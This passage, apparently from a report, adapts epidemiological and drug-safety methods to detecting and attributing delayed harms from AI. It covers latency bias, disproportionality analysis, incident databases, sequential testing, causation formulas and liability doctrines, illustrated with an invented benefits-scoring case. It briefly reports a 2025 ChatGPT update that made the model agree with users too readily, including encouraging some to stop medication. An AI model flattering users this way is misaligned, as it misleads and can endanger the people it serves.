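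Analysts can also correct for growth by fitting a gamma distribution to the observed latencies and subtracting *r* from its rate. But when growth is fast, this magnifies small errors. In the exponential example, the expected observed average is 1.12 years, which the correction converts to the true mean of five years. If chance lowers the observed average to 1.0 years, the corrected mean is 3.3 years, and if chance raises it to 1.3, the corrected mean is 13 years. Above 1.44 years, the correction gives no valid mean. Charniga and colleagues recommend correcting for truncation instead. They advise against making both corrections at once, because the two partly account for the same missing cases and together overestimate the delay.

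Correcting for truncation works best when observation has lasted nearly as long as the slowest cases take to appear. Charniga and colleagues report that for the first strain of COVID-19, this correction raised one estimate of the mean incubation period from 3.49 days to 4.69, and the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. Most people infected in the first weeks of an outbreak have fallen ill within a month, so the data cover most of the distribution of incubation periods.

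Many harms from AI may take longer to surface than AI has been in use, and the cases recorded so far cannot show how many. Suppose every recorded delay is under four years. All harms might surface within four years, or one in five might follow that pattern while the other four take decades. Both possibilities predict the same relative frequencies in the data, because none of the slow cases has surfaced yet. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, show that truncated cases alone are compatible with any share of delays extending beyond the observation period.

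An analyst can fit a smooth curve such as a gamma distribution, but the curve's shape then determines the estimate for the years not yet observed. Seaman and colleagues warn that a good fit is little reassurance, because an analyst can check the fit only over the years already observed. The shape has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the harm develops. For AIDS, *Estimating the Incubation Period of AIDS* (Bacchetti, 1989) found that the risk was close to zero for two years after infection and then rose until about the seventh year, which rules out an exponential curve. No comparable evidence exists for dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill.

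A latency distribution estimated from good data on one group may not hold for another. In *The Impact of Uncertainty in the AIDS Incubation Period*, Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1991) estimated incubation periods from three groups of patients and got substantially different results. All three estimates fitted the reported number of AIDS cases equally well but implied very different numbers of infections. Using a latency distribution from adult chatbot users to predict harm among teenagers would carry the same risk.

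### If growth stops or versions differ

AI use cannot double every year forever, and the bias shrinks when growth slows, but only gradually. Suppose that in the exponential example the number of new users doubles every year for a long time and then stays constant. Four years after growth stops, new cases have an average latency of only 2.3 years. After ten years the average is 3.7, still well short of the true five.

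If the number of new users falls, the bias reverses, because people who started long ago outnumber those who started recently. After a long decline, with the number of new users halving every ten years, new cases in the same example have an average latency of 7.7 years. The reversal can happen while a product is more popular than ever, because the bias depends on how many people are starting to use it, and that number must eventually fall once most potential users have tried it. A rise in recorded latencies at that point would not mean that the product had begun to cause harms that take longer to appear.

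Different versions of a model may also cause harm at different speeds, in which case no single latency distribution describes the product. Comparing versions is difficult because the newer one has always had less time to cause late harms. If two versions have the same exponential latency distribution, with a mean of five years, and everyone starts using each version at its launch, the cases seen so far will have an average latency of 1.7 years for a version launched four years ago and 0.9 years for one launched two years ago. The newer version will therefore seem to cause harm almost twice as fast.

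Epidemiologists had this problem with COVID-19 variants. In *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals*, Pung, Russell and Kucharski (2024) simulated two variants that differed by one day in the average time between one infection and the next. With 100 pairs of patients and exact infection dates, a study would have a 32% to 66% chance of detecting the difference, depending on how quickly patients isolated. Few studies of AI harm are likely to have 100 well-dated cases for each version.

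A retired version is easier to study in one respect, because nobody new is exposed to it. Growth in use no longer distorts the measured delays, and each further year of observation captures more of the missing cases, provided that exposure records survive.

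## How a harm is detected in reports and records

Analysts can estimate how long a harm takes to appear only after someone has noticed it. A few case reports may be enough to reveal a strange or sudden harm, as they were for most drug withdrawals. For other harms, analysts have to search for a signal in larger datasets. Voluntary reports come from people who already suspect a product, but linked records can reveal a harm that nobody suspected, because they combine data on who used a product with data on what happened to them afterwards.

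### Counting voluntary reports

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. The number of reports about a drug means little by itself, because a popular drug attracts more reports of every kind. Analysts therefore check whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. They sort every report in the database into one of four groups and count them:

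| | Reports of the harm | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | *a* | *b* |
| All other products | *c* | *d* |

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 such reports about one companion chatbot, of which 20 describe panic attacks, and 50,000 about other AI products, of which 100 describe panic attacks. The shares are 2% and 0.2%, so the proportional reporting ratio is 10. The reporting odds ratio uses odds (20 to 980 and 100 to 49,900) instead of shares and is almost the same.

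Both ratios are unreliable when the counts are small. If an analyst expects only 0.05 reports of a reaction to a product, a single report gives a ratio of 20. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1, more strongly when fewer reports support it. They divide the observed number of reports by the expected number. In the example, panic attacks account for 120 of all 51,000 reports, so the chatbot's 1,000 reports should include about 2.35 of them, and the observed 20 are 8.5 times as many. One common form of shrinkage adds a half to both counts. This lowers the chatbot's ratio only from 8.5 to 7.2, but it lowers the single-report ratio from 20 to 2.7.

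Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual measures and thresholds:

| Measure | Definition | Chatbot example | Usual threshold for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | [*a*/(*a*+*b*)] / [*c*/(*c*+*d*)] | 10 | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4 |
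| Reporting odds ratio (ROR) | (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) | 10.2 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| Information component (IC) | Base-2 logarithm of observed/expected | 3.1 before shrinkage | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| Empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) | Observed/expected, shrunk by an amount estimated from the whole database | Somewhat below 8.5 | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

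*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that databases of such reports contain nobody who used the product without trouble, so they cannot be used to calculate risk. The 20 reports could come from 2,000 users or 20 million, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the chatbot's users are ten times as likely to have panic attacks. Cutroneo and colleagues call a high ratio a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a signal in the full sense only after someone has read the reports and judged that the product could plausibly be the cause.

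Publicity also distorts the counts. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's global database for reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib (*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 2018). The first report arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. The association crossed the EBGM threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug. Of the 2,422 reports the database eventually held, 93% described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it.

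For delayed harms, analysts have also tried looking for unusual delays instead of unusual numbers of reports. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* tested this approach on drug reactions that take a long time to appear, and concluded that it does not work well enough to replace disproportionality analysis as a screening tool. One difficulty is that people remember delays only roughly. Someone may report six or eight days as a week, and memories of when something began years ago are probably less accurate.

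### Products that share a model

Disproportionality analysis compares a product with all the others, so it fails if most of the others have the same fault. Many AI products run on the same few models. Suppose that 45,000 of the 50,000 reports about other products concern products built on the same model as the companion chatbot, and that panic attacks make up 2% of those reports too. These products have 900 reports of panic attacks, and the remaining products have 10. The share among all other products rises to 1.82%, so the chatbot's ratio falls from 10 to 1.1 and the signal disappears, even though the chatbot's own reports are unchanged.

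Drug safety researchers call this masking, or competition bias. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the suspected competitors. Leaving out the products that share the model restores the ratio of 10. An analyst could also treat the model itself as the product, since 920 of the 46,000 reports on products built on it, again 2%, describe panic attacks. Both analyses require knowing which model each product was running when the harm occurred, which companies often do not disclose.

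*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* dealt with a similar problem. Methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports on the drugs being compared. It still showed no strong signal when the analysts compared it with all drugs taken by children, so masking had not hidden one. But when they compared the other ADHD drugs with methylphenidate alone, the signals for those drugs grew 4.8-fold. According to the study, serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported reactions. Serious masking is probably more common among AI products, because one fault in a widely used model can affect hundreds of products at once.

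Too narrow a comparison can cause the same problem. Heart damage from a new cancer drug may stand out against reports on all drugs but not against reports on other cancer drugs, many of which also harm the heart. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as checks. An analyst who compared a companion chatbot only with other companion chatbots could miss a harm they all cause.

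### What AI incident databases can detect

The main public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test how well such a database tracks real events, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those mandatory reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which anyone can add to.

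From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). Shifting one count by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation, so late reporting was not the main reason for the mismatch.

Abraham and colleagues also used each series separately to classify every month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

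(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Part of the mismatch may arise because some of the database's entries concern incidents outside California or Teslas under human supervision. But a rise in news about self-driving accidents is weak evidence that collisions are rising.

The mean delay before a self-driving incident was reported was 170 days, while the median for deepfake incidents after 2021 was one day. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a great deal. The parameters of Abraham and colleagues' delay model suggest a median closer to 17 days for self-driving incidents. These figures cover only visible events that someone connected with AI.

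California's mileage figures let analysts calculate the number of incidents per mile driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles fell, though the fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). Without the mileage, analysts couldn't tell whether a flat count meant a steady risk or a falling risk offset by more driving.

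Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for exposure and media attention, they dated a lasting rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. Popularity among programmers is a crude measure of how many people a deepfake reaches, and the analysis found this early rise only in hindsight.

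A similar problem affects counts of chatbot conversations about self-harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used the AI Incident Database to estimate a minimum number of US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The minimum was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from three entries that each covered many people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single company disclosure can therefore outweigh all the individual cases in the database. To address this, the framework estimates harm and exposure separately, and gives no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

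News-based databases are more useful for showing that a kind of harm exists. Someone who knows the industry can also learn a lot from individual entries. Abraham and colleagues used them to identify when Waymo, and later its rival Cruise, began to add risk on California's roads, and when Cruise stopped.

### Reports from the people affected

Several researchers want AI to have reporting systems more like those for drugs and vaccines. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends a public system that would collect reports of failures from developers and users, starting small and growing over time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. The organization running the scheme, such as the developer, a hospital or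 a charity, would pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. Because every report would name the AI system, analysts could calculate the ratios used for drugs, which they cannot do with a list of news stories.

Dai and colleagues describe an informal version of this process. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT agree with its users too readily, and people posted examples online, including some in which it encouraged them to stop taking medication. OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. News of the fault spread quickly because it affected almost every user and produced funny or shocking screenshots. A fault that harmed only people with irregular earnings might never have attracted the same attention.

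A reporting scheme could still have helped in the invented benefits case, because people can report the decision that precedes a delayed harm. If enough refused claimants had known that a model had scored them and had complained during 2027, a cluster of reports from people with irregular earnings might have exposed the fault before the first evictions in January 2028. Someone who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot has no such decision to report.

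Social media can supply reports of harm without a reporting scheme. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It flagged 575,000 as being about harm from AI, of which about 14% concerned psychological distress. The posts revealed some harms missing from the expert-made list used for comparison, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. But in a manual check, only about 70% of the flagged posts were really about harm from AI. Reddit users are also more often young, male and American than the general population, and the number of posts grew as more people used AI. The main limitation is that people who write such posts have already connected their problem with AI.

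### Searching linked records

A linked-records study can find a harm even if neither the patient nor the doctor has connected it to its cause. The simplest kind, a cohort study, compares exposed people with unexposed ones, as the study of DES daughters did. Patadia and colleagues used the health records of about 30 million people in four European countries to work out when such a comparison could have revealed the danger of rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) did the same with the records of British family doctors, using two other methods.

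| Data and method | Harm | When the signal would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| European health records, comparison of users with non-users | Heart attack | July–September 2000 |
| British records, case-crossover | Heart attack, stroke or heart failure | Within 2 years of the UK launch in May 1999 |
| British records, nested case-control | Heart attack, stroke or heart failure | Within 3 years of the UK launch |
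| Voluntary reports worldwide | Heart attack | October–December 2004 |

These dates are optimistic. Patadia and colleagues estimate that the data would have reached analysts six months to a year late. Their method did not correct for differences between users and non-users of rofecoxib. The estimated risk among users was 4.5 times that of non-users in the third quarter of 2000 but later settled at about twice, so chance or bias probably inflated the first figure. An early signal also might not have led to early action. By June 2000, a clinical trial had shown more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with another painkiller, but the result was at first attributed to a protective effect of the other drug.

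For the nested case-control study, Moslemzadeh and colleagues started with 3,218 rofecoxib users who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They matched each with up to four other users of the same age and sex at the same medical practice, and compared how many in each group were currently taking the drug. Current use was associated with an 18% higher risk than past use. The case-crossover study included only the people who had fallen ill, and compared their use of the drug in the three months before the illness with their use in earlier three-month periods. In that study, use was associated with an 83% higher risk.

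*Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews several self-controlled designs, including the case-crossover. In these designs, each person serves as their own comparison, so genes, upbringing and anything else that stays constant cannot distort the result. The self-controlled case series, another of these designs, starts from the exposure and compares how often the outcome occurs soon afterwards with how often it occurs at other times in the same person. Because self-controlled designs do not require a separate unexposed group, they are attractive when almost everyone is exposed, as in a vaccination campaign.

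They can mislead when use is growing, as it is for AI. If more people take up a product every month, anyone who falls ill is more likely to have been using it just before the illness than a year earlier, even if the product is harmless. This may explain part of the gap between the 83% and the 18%, because rofecoxib was a new drug that many patients had only recently started. A case-time-control study corrects for this by measuring the same trend in people who did not fall ill. If the odds of using a chatbot are 1.8 times as high in the later period among people who had a breakdown, but 1.5 times as high among people who did not, the corrected ratio is 1.8/1.5, or 1.2.

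Self-controlled designs also need an outcome with a clear date and an effect that soon wears off. They could test whether psychiatric emergencies follow weeks of unusually heavy chatbot use, if the analyst could rule out that people use a chatbot more because they are already becoming ill. They would be of little use for studying loneliness that grows over two years or a doctor's gradual loss of skill.

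For slow harms, analysts can instead run a cohort study with lagged exposure, which ignores outcomes that come too soon after the exposure to have been caused by it. *Association between prolactin increasing antipsychotic use and the risk of breast cancer* started counting cancers 180 days after a patient's first prescription. According to the study, a tumour may grow for years or decades before diagnosis, but following patients for that long was not feasible. Its justification for the short lag was that the drugs were suspected of speeding up tumour growth, not of starting tumours.

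In the benefits case, a six-month lag would remove from the count evictions that were already under way when the model scored a claim. Under the latency curve assumed earlier, the lag would discard only about 4% of the evictions the model caused, while following each claimant for only a year would miss about 77%.

### Testing the data repeatedly

A regulator that wants early warning has to check the data often, but frequent checks produce more false alarms. A single test at the usual 5% significance level gives a false alarm for one harmless product in twenty. If an analyst repeats the test ten times at regular intervals as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%.

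The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for repeated checks in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The analyst has to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for, and a bad choice can delay a signal or miss it. A later version, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), avoids this by using whatever increase best fits the data so far. If the analyst expected *E* cases by now and has observed a larger number *O*, the test statistic is

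*O* × ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*)

The statistic is zero if there are no more cases than expected. The analyst declares a signal as soon as the statistic exceeds a critical value fixed before monitoring begins. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023), Schuemie, Bu and colleagues choose this value by simulating the whole monitoring programme many times for a harmless product and recording the highest statistic in each run. No more than 5% of the runs exceed the value they choose.

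For example, a plan to monitor until 20 cases are expected has a critical value of about 3.6. Halfway through, when 10 cases are expected, 20 observed cases give a statistic of 3.9, which is a signal, but 19 give only 3.2. A single test planned for that point would have needed 16 cases, four fewer, because it doesn't have to allow for repeated checks.

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health maintenance organisations, has used sequential tests since 2005. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, report two early successes. The system detected a higher risk of seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which led doctors to give the chickenpox vaccine separately. It also found no link between a new meningitis vaccine and Guillain–Barré syndrome,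 a nerve disorder, although voluntary reports of the syndrome had increased.

The FDA often uses MaxSPRT to monitor the safety of medical products, according to Schuemie and colleagues. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied it every month. More than half of the 18 recent vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed tested the data every week.

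The method suits vaccines because many people receive them within a few months and most suspected reactions would appear within days or weeks. Gandhi and colleagues, who work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, consider it less suitable for harms such as cancer that take months or years to develop. It also has little power to detect small increases in risk early.

The expected number of cases can also be wrong. When the Datalink's developers tried sequential testing on old data, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what they expected from earlier trials. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because the health organisations had become better at collecting data. Similarly, an analyst who compared evictions after the benefit model's launch with those in earlier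 years could blame the model for evictions caused by rising rents.

Schuemie and colleagues measure such errors with negative controls, which are outcomes that the exposure cannot plausibly cause. For the 2009 swine flu vaccine they chose 93, including bruised toes. A sound method should find no link between the vaccine and a bruised toe. Comparisons with the previous year often found such links, but a self-controlled design mostly did not. Correcting for this kind of error changed the results more than correcting for repeated tests did. The charity's analyst could likewise check whether tenants with low scores from the benefit model differed from other tenants in, for example, how often they broke a bone.

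Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They propose formal tests in two stages for models that diagnose patients or predict risk. The first checks whether the patients or the data have changed since before release. If they have, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. Analysing the data repeatedly would reduce the number of cases that doctors have to review.

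The first stage can partly avoid latency, because a change in the kind of patients is visible before their outcomes are known. Measuring performance requires the correct answers, which may arrive late or never. If a model predicts five-year survival, the answers are complete only after five years. Because these tests look for deterioration, they would also pass a model that was wrong from its first day, like the one in the benefits case, if the original evaluation had missed the fault.

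### How many people it takes

The number of users needed to detect a harm depends heavily on how common the outcome already is. Suppose a product raises the risk of a one-in-a-million disease a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Among 30,000 users, the chance of at least one case is then about 95% (1 − 0.9999^30,000), and the expected number of cases is three. Without the product, the expected number would be 0.03, so even one case would be surprising.

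Now suppose that a product raises the risk of a common outcome by 10%, from 1% to 1.1%. Cases will be plentiful with or without the product, so the analyst has to compare users with non-users. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With risks of 0.01 and 0.011, this gives

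*n* = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0109) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000

| | Rare outcome | Common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the product | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Risk with the product | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 100 |
| People needed | About 30,000 users | About 163,000 users and 163,000 non-users |
| Expected cases among those users | 3 | About 1,790 |
| Of which due to the product | Nearly all 3 | About 163 |

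The product whose harm is harder to detect harms users at ten times the rate, one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. The comparison slightly understates how much harder the common outcome is to detect, because its figure allows a 20% chance of missing the harm. If the same chance were allowed for the rare outcome, about 16,000 users would be enough to detect it.

Smaller effects require much larger groups to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two risks. Detecting a 5% rise in the common outcome would require about 637,000 people in each group. For the benefit model, which raised evictions from 40 to 44 per 1,000, the formula gives about 39,500 per group. The agency scored 50,000 people with irregular earnings, so an analyst could probably have detected the harm by comparing them with a similar number of unscored claimants, but only after most of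 the evictions had happened.

Large AI products have more than enough users for studies of delayed harm, but analysts lack a way to link those users to data on their later health or finances, and a comparison group that resembles them. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct for differences between the groups. Suppose people who choose companion chatbots were already 10% more likely than others to develop depression. A large enough study would find a statistically significant link even if the chatbots were harmless, and adding more people would narrow the margin of error without removing the bias.

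## Why a detected harm is not traced to its cause

In the invented benefits case, 27 months passed between the charity analyst's signal and the inquiry's finding that the model was responsible. Part of the difficulty is that "cause" can mean two things. General causation means that an exposure can produce an outcome in at least some people. Individual causation, which lawyers call specific causation, means that it produced the outcome in a particular person. Anyone who sues over a toxic substance has to prove both (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, *Differential Etiology*). Epidemiology deals with general causation, according to the *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* for American judges (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011). So an inquiry could prove that the benefit model increased evictions, and the care worker could still be unable to prove that it caused hers.

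### General causation

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal, in *The Environment and Disease* (1965).

| Consideration | What supports a causal explanation | Possible evidence in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A large relative risk | Weak, since evictions are only 1.1 times as frequent |
| Consistency | Similar results from different places and methods | The same rise at other agencies that use the model |
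| Specificity | A link limited to certain people or outcomes | A rise only among people with irregular earnings |
| Temporality | The exposure comes first | Rent arrears that begin after the refusal |
| Gradient | More exposure, more harm | More evictions where the model cut off more months of benefit |
| Plausibility | A known mechanism | Lost benefit leads to unpaid rent |
| Coherence | No conflict with other knowledge | Delays that match the usual course from arrears to eviction |
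| Experiment | Less harm once the exposure stops | Fewer evictions after the agency withdraws the model |
| Analogy | Similar exposures cause similar harm | Evictions after other wrongful refusals |

Hill wrote that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable and none could settle the matter. One of his examples was a group of about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national death rates, about one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from sinus cancer would have been expected. Deaths from other causes were close to normal, and all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

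A diffuse harm lacks the strong statistical association that made the refinery data so convincing. Hill noted that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. Any hidden factor that explained the difference in lung cancer deaths would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily find it. Diet or lack of exercise might be enough to explain the smaller difference in coronary thrombosis deaths. With a relative risk of 1.1, many more ordinary differences between users and non-users could explain the result.

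A drop in harm after a model is withdrawn is evidence that the model caused it, but delay weakens this evidence. Under the latency curve assumed earlier, half of the evictions due to the model's last wrongful refusals would come more than 20 months after the agency withdrew it. An analyst would therefore see little improvement in the first year.

### The probability of causation

For one person, the usual estimate is the probability of causation: the chance that someone who had the exposure and suffered the outcome would otherwise have escaped it. If RR is the relative risk, the formula is

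(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot, that 1% of them would have developed depression anyway, and that the chatbot's relative risk is 1.1. The chatbot then causes 10,000 extra cases, raising the total from 100,000 to 110,000. But the probability that it caused any one person's depression is only 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The benefit model has the same relative risk, so the probability that it caused any one of the 2,200 evictions is also about 9%.

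Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not, and the formula gives a probability above 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. In 1982 a US court applied this test to people who had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome after a swine flu vaccination, in a ruling quoted in Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. The court applied it to cases with a given latency, so a claimant's prospects depended on how soon after the vaccination the illness began. Insurance schemes in some countries also look for a doubled risk before they accept a cancer as occupational, according to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces*. Under such a rule, every claimant who relied on the statistics could lose even if the chatbot had caused 10,000 cases of depression.

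The formula is exact only under demanding assumptions. The relative risk must reflect the exposure alone, and the claimant must resemble the people in the study. The exposure must also never prevent the outcome in anyone or merely hasten a harm that would have happened anyway.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses an imaginary aspirin trial to show why it matters whether a treatment can prevent an outcome in some people while causing it in others. In the trial, 30 of every 100 people who take aspirin for a headache recover, compared with 12 of every 100 who do not. Ann took aspirin and recovered. If aspirin never keeps anyone ill, the 12 who would have recovered anyway are among the 30, so the chance that it cured Ann is 18/30, or 60%. But the trial would give the same totals if aspirin cured all 30 and kept a different 12 people ill who would otherwise have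 recovered, in which case it certainly cured Ann. No trial can rule this out, because nobody can both take and not take aspirin for the same headache. The data therefore only narrow the probability to between 60% and 100%.

A chatbot could plausibly have such mixed effects, comforting some lonely people and isolating others. If it prevented 40,000 cases of depression and caused 50,000, the total would still be 110,000 and the relative risk 1.1. The true probability of causation would be 45%, five times what the formula gives.

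The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that the formula also misses cases where an exposure makes harm happen sooner. Courts count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have come later, as Höfler (2005) explains in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, but a study that only counts cases may show no difference. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two pairs of twins, with one twin exposed in each pair. In the first pair, the exposure causes one twin to die early, and the other dies later but before the study ends. Both twins in the second pair survive. One of the two exposed twins and one of the two unexposed twins have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the exposure caused the only death in the exposed group.

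Refusing a benefit could easily speed up an eviction in this way. Even if rising rents would have forced the care worker out of her home in 2031, the model still caused her to lose it in 2029. But a study that counted all evictions up to 2032 would treat hers as one that would have happened anyway. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complained that experts equated the formula with the probability of causation so often that the error had entered legal precedents and legislation.

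If the relative risk is free of bias, 9% is therefore a minimum. Dawid and colleagues stress that an exposure can still be the probable cause of a harm when the relative risk is below 2. They add that the probabilities for different causes can total more than 100%, because a harm may need several causes at once. For example, the refusal and the rent increase could each have been necessary for the same eviction.

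### When everyone is exposed

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a cause is hardest to identify when it is present everywhere. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would find only what makes some smokers more vulnerable, and would conclude that the disease was genetic. In a real example Rose gave, death rates from heart and circulatory disease tended to be higher in British towns with softer water, but the pattern disappeared within Scotland because all the water there was soft.

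Marmot notes in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that epidemiologists distrust attempts to trace a harm to its cause by comparing populations with different levels of exposure. The people who fall ill in the more exposed population may not be the ones who were exposed.

A software update can expose every user overnight. Users quickly noticed the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. If it had instead raised every user's risk of depression by a tenth, comparing users with one another would not have revealed the increase. An analyst could compare the months before and after the update, but would have to rule out everything else that changed at the same time.

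Similarly, an analyst who studied only claimants scored by the benefit model might correctly find that people with savings or helpful relatives kept their homes. This could lead the analyst to blame the evictions on personal circumstances rather than the model.

### When the outcome has no signature

For the Italian asbestos workers described earlier, the formula gives each death from mesothelioma a 98% probability of being due to the work, and each death from lung cancer 68%. Lung cancer cases are much harder to attribute because the disease looks much the same whatever its cause, and about a third of the men who died of it would probably have done so without the asbestos.

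An eviction or a case of depression carries even less evidence of its cause, but records of who was exposed can sometimes supply that evidence. Suppose the benefit model's logs show that it led caseworkers to refuse 2,000 valid claims, and that all 200 extra evictions happened to these claimants. At the background rate of 40 per 1,000, another 80 of them would have been evicted anyway. The probability of causation for an eviction in this group is then 200 out of 280, or 71%, and it is zero for evictions among the other 48,000 people the model scored.

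The care worker belongs to the smaller group, so the logs would raise her probability from 9% to 71%, which is enough for a court. Her refusal letter alone would not do this, because the agency also refused claims for good reasons.

### When there are many possible sources

Doctors could recognise the cancer caused by DES, but many patients could not discover which company had made the drug. About 200 companies had produced it from the same formula, sold it to wholesalers and kept no records of the patients. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California attributed the lack of evidence mainly to the passage of time.

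In an earlier California case, two hunters had both fired carelessly towards the same man, and one had hit him in the eye. Each was liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. Judith Sindell's case was harder because 200 companies could have made the DES her mother took, and only a few of them were in court. The judges created market-share liability. If the companies sued had together sold a substantial share of the drug, each would pay in proportion to its own share, unless it proved that it could not have made what the mother took. One company had already been dismissed from the case after showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

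English courts faced the same problem with the cancer mesothelioma. The claimants in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002) had breathed asbestos dust in more than one job. One fibre or many might have triggered the disease, so nobody could show which employer was responsible. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided unanimously for the claimants, according to Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*. An employer that had negligently and materially increased the risk could be liable without proof that its dust had caused the disease.

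In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the court limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, letting a victim recover the full sum from any one liable employer. The UK Supreme Court later applied the rule to a victim whose only other exposure was to the low level of asbestos in ordinary air. According to the legal blog Insurereinsure, such claimants do not have to prove that the exposure at work doubled their risk. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a lung cancer case, each of six employers paid in proportion to the risk it had added.

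Dividing responsibility by risk requires a lot of information. Ross's software uses the concentration and potency of the fibres and the timing of each exposure. In the earlier example, a year of exposure in 1970 counted four times as much as an equal year in 1985. If the fibres in 1985 were 50 times as potent, the later employer's share would be 50/54, or 93%. Only the ratios matter, so the calculation can work without dust measurements if someone can estimate how the jobs compared.

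A person who becomes dependent on companion chatbots may have used four of them, and usage records could show when and for how long they used each one. But no study has established how strongly one chatbot promotes dependence compared with another, or how the risk of dependence changes with time since use.

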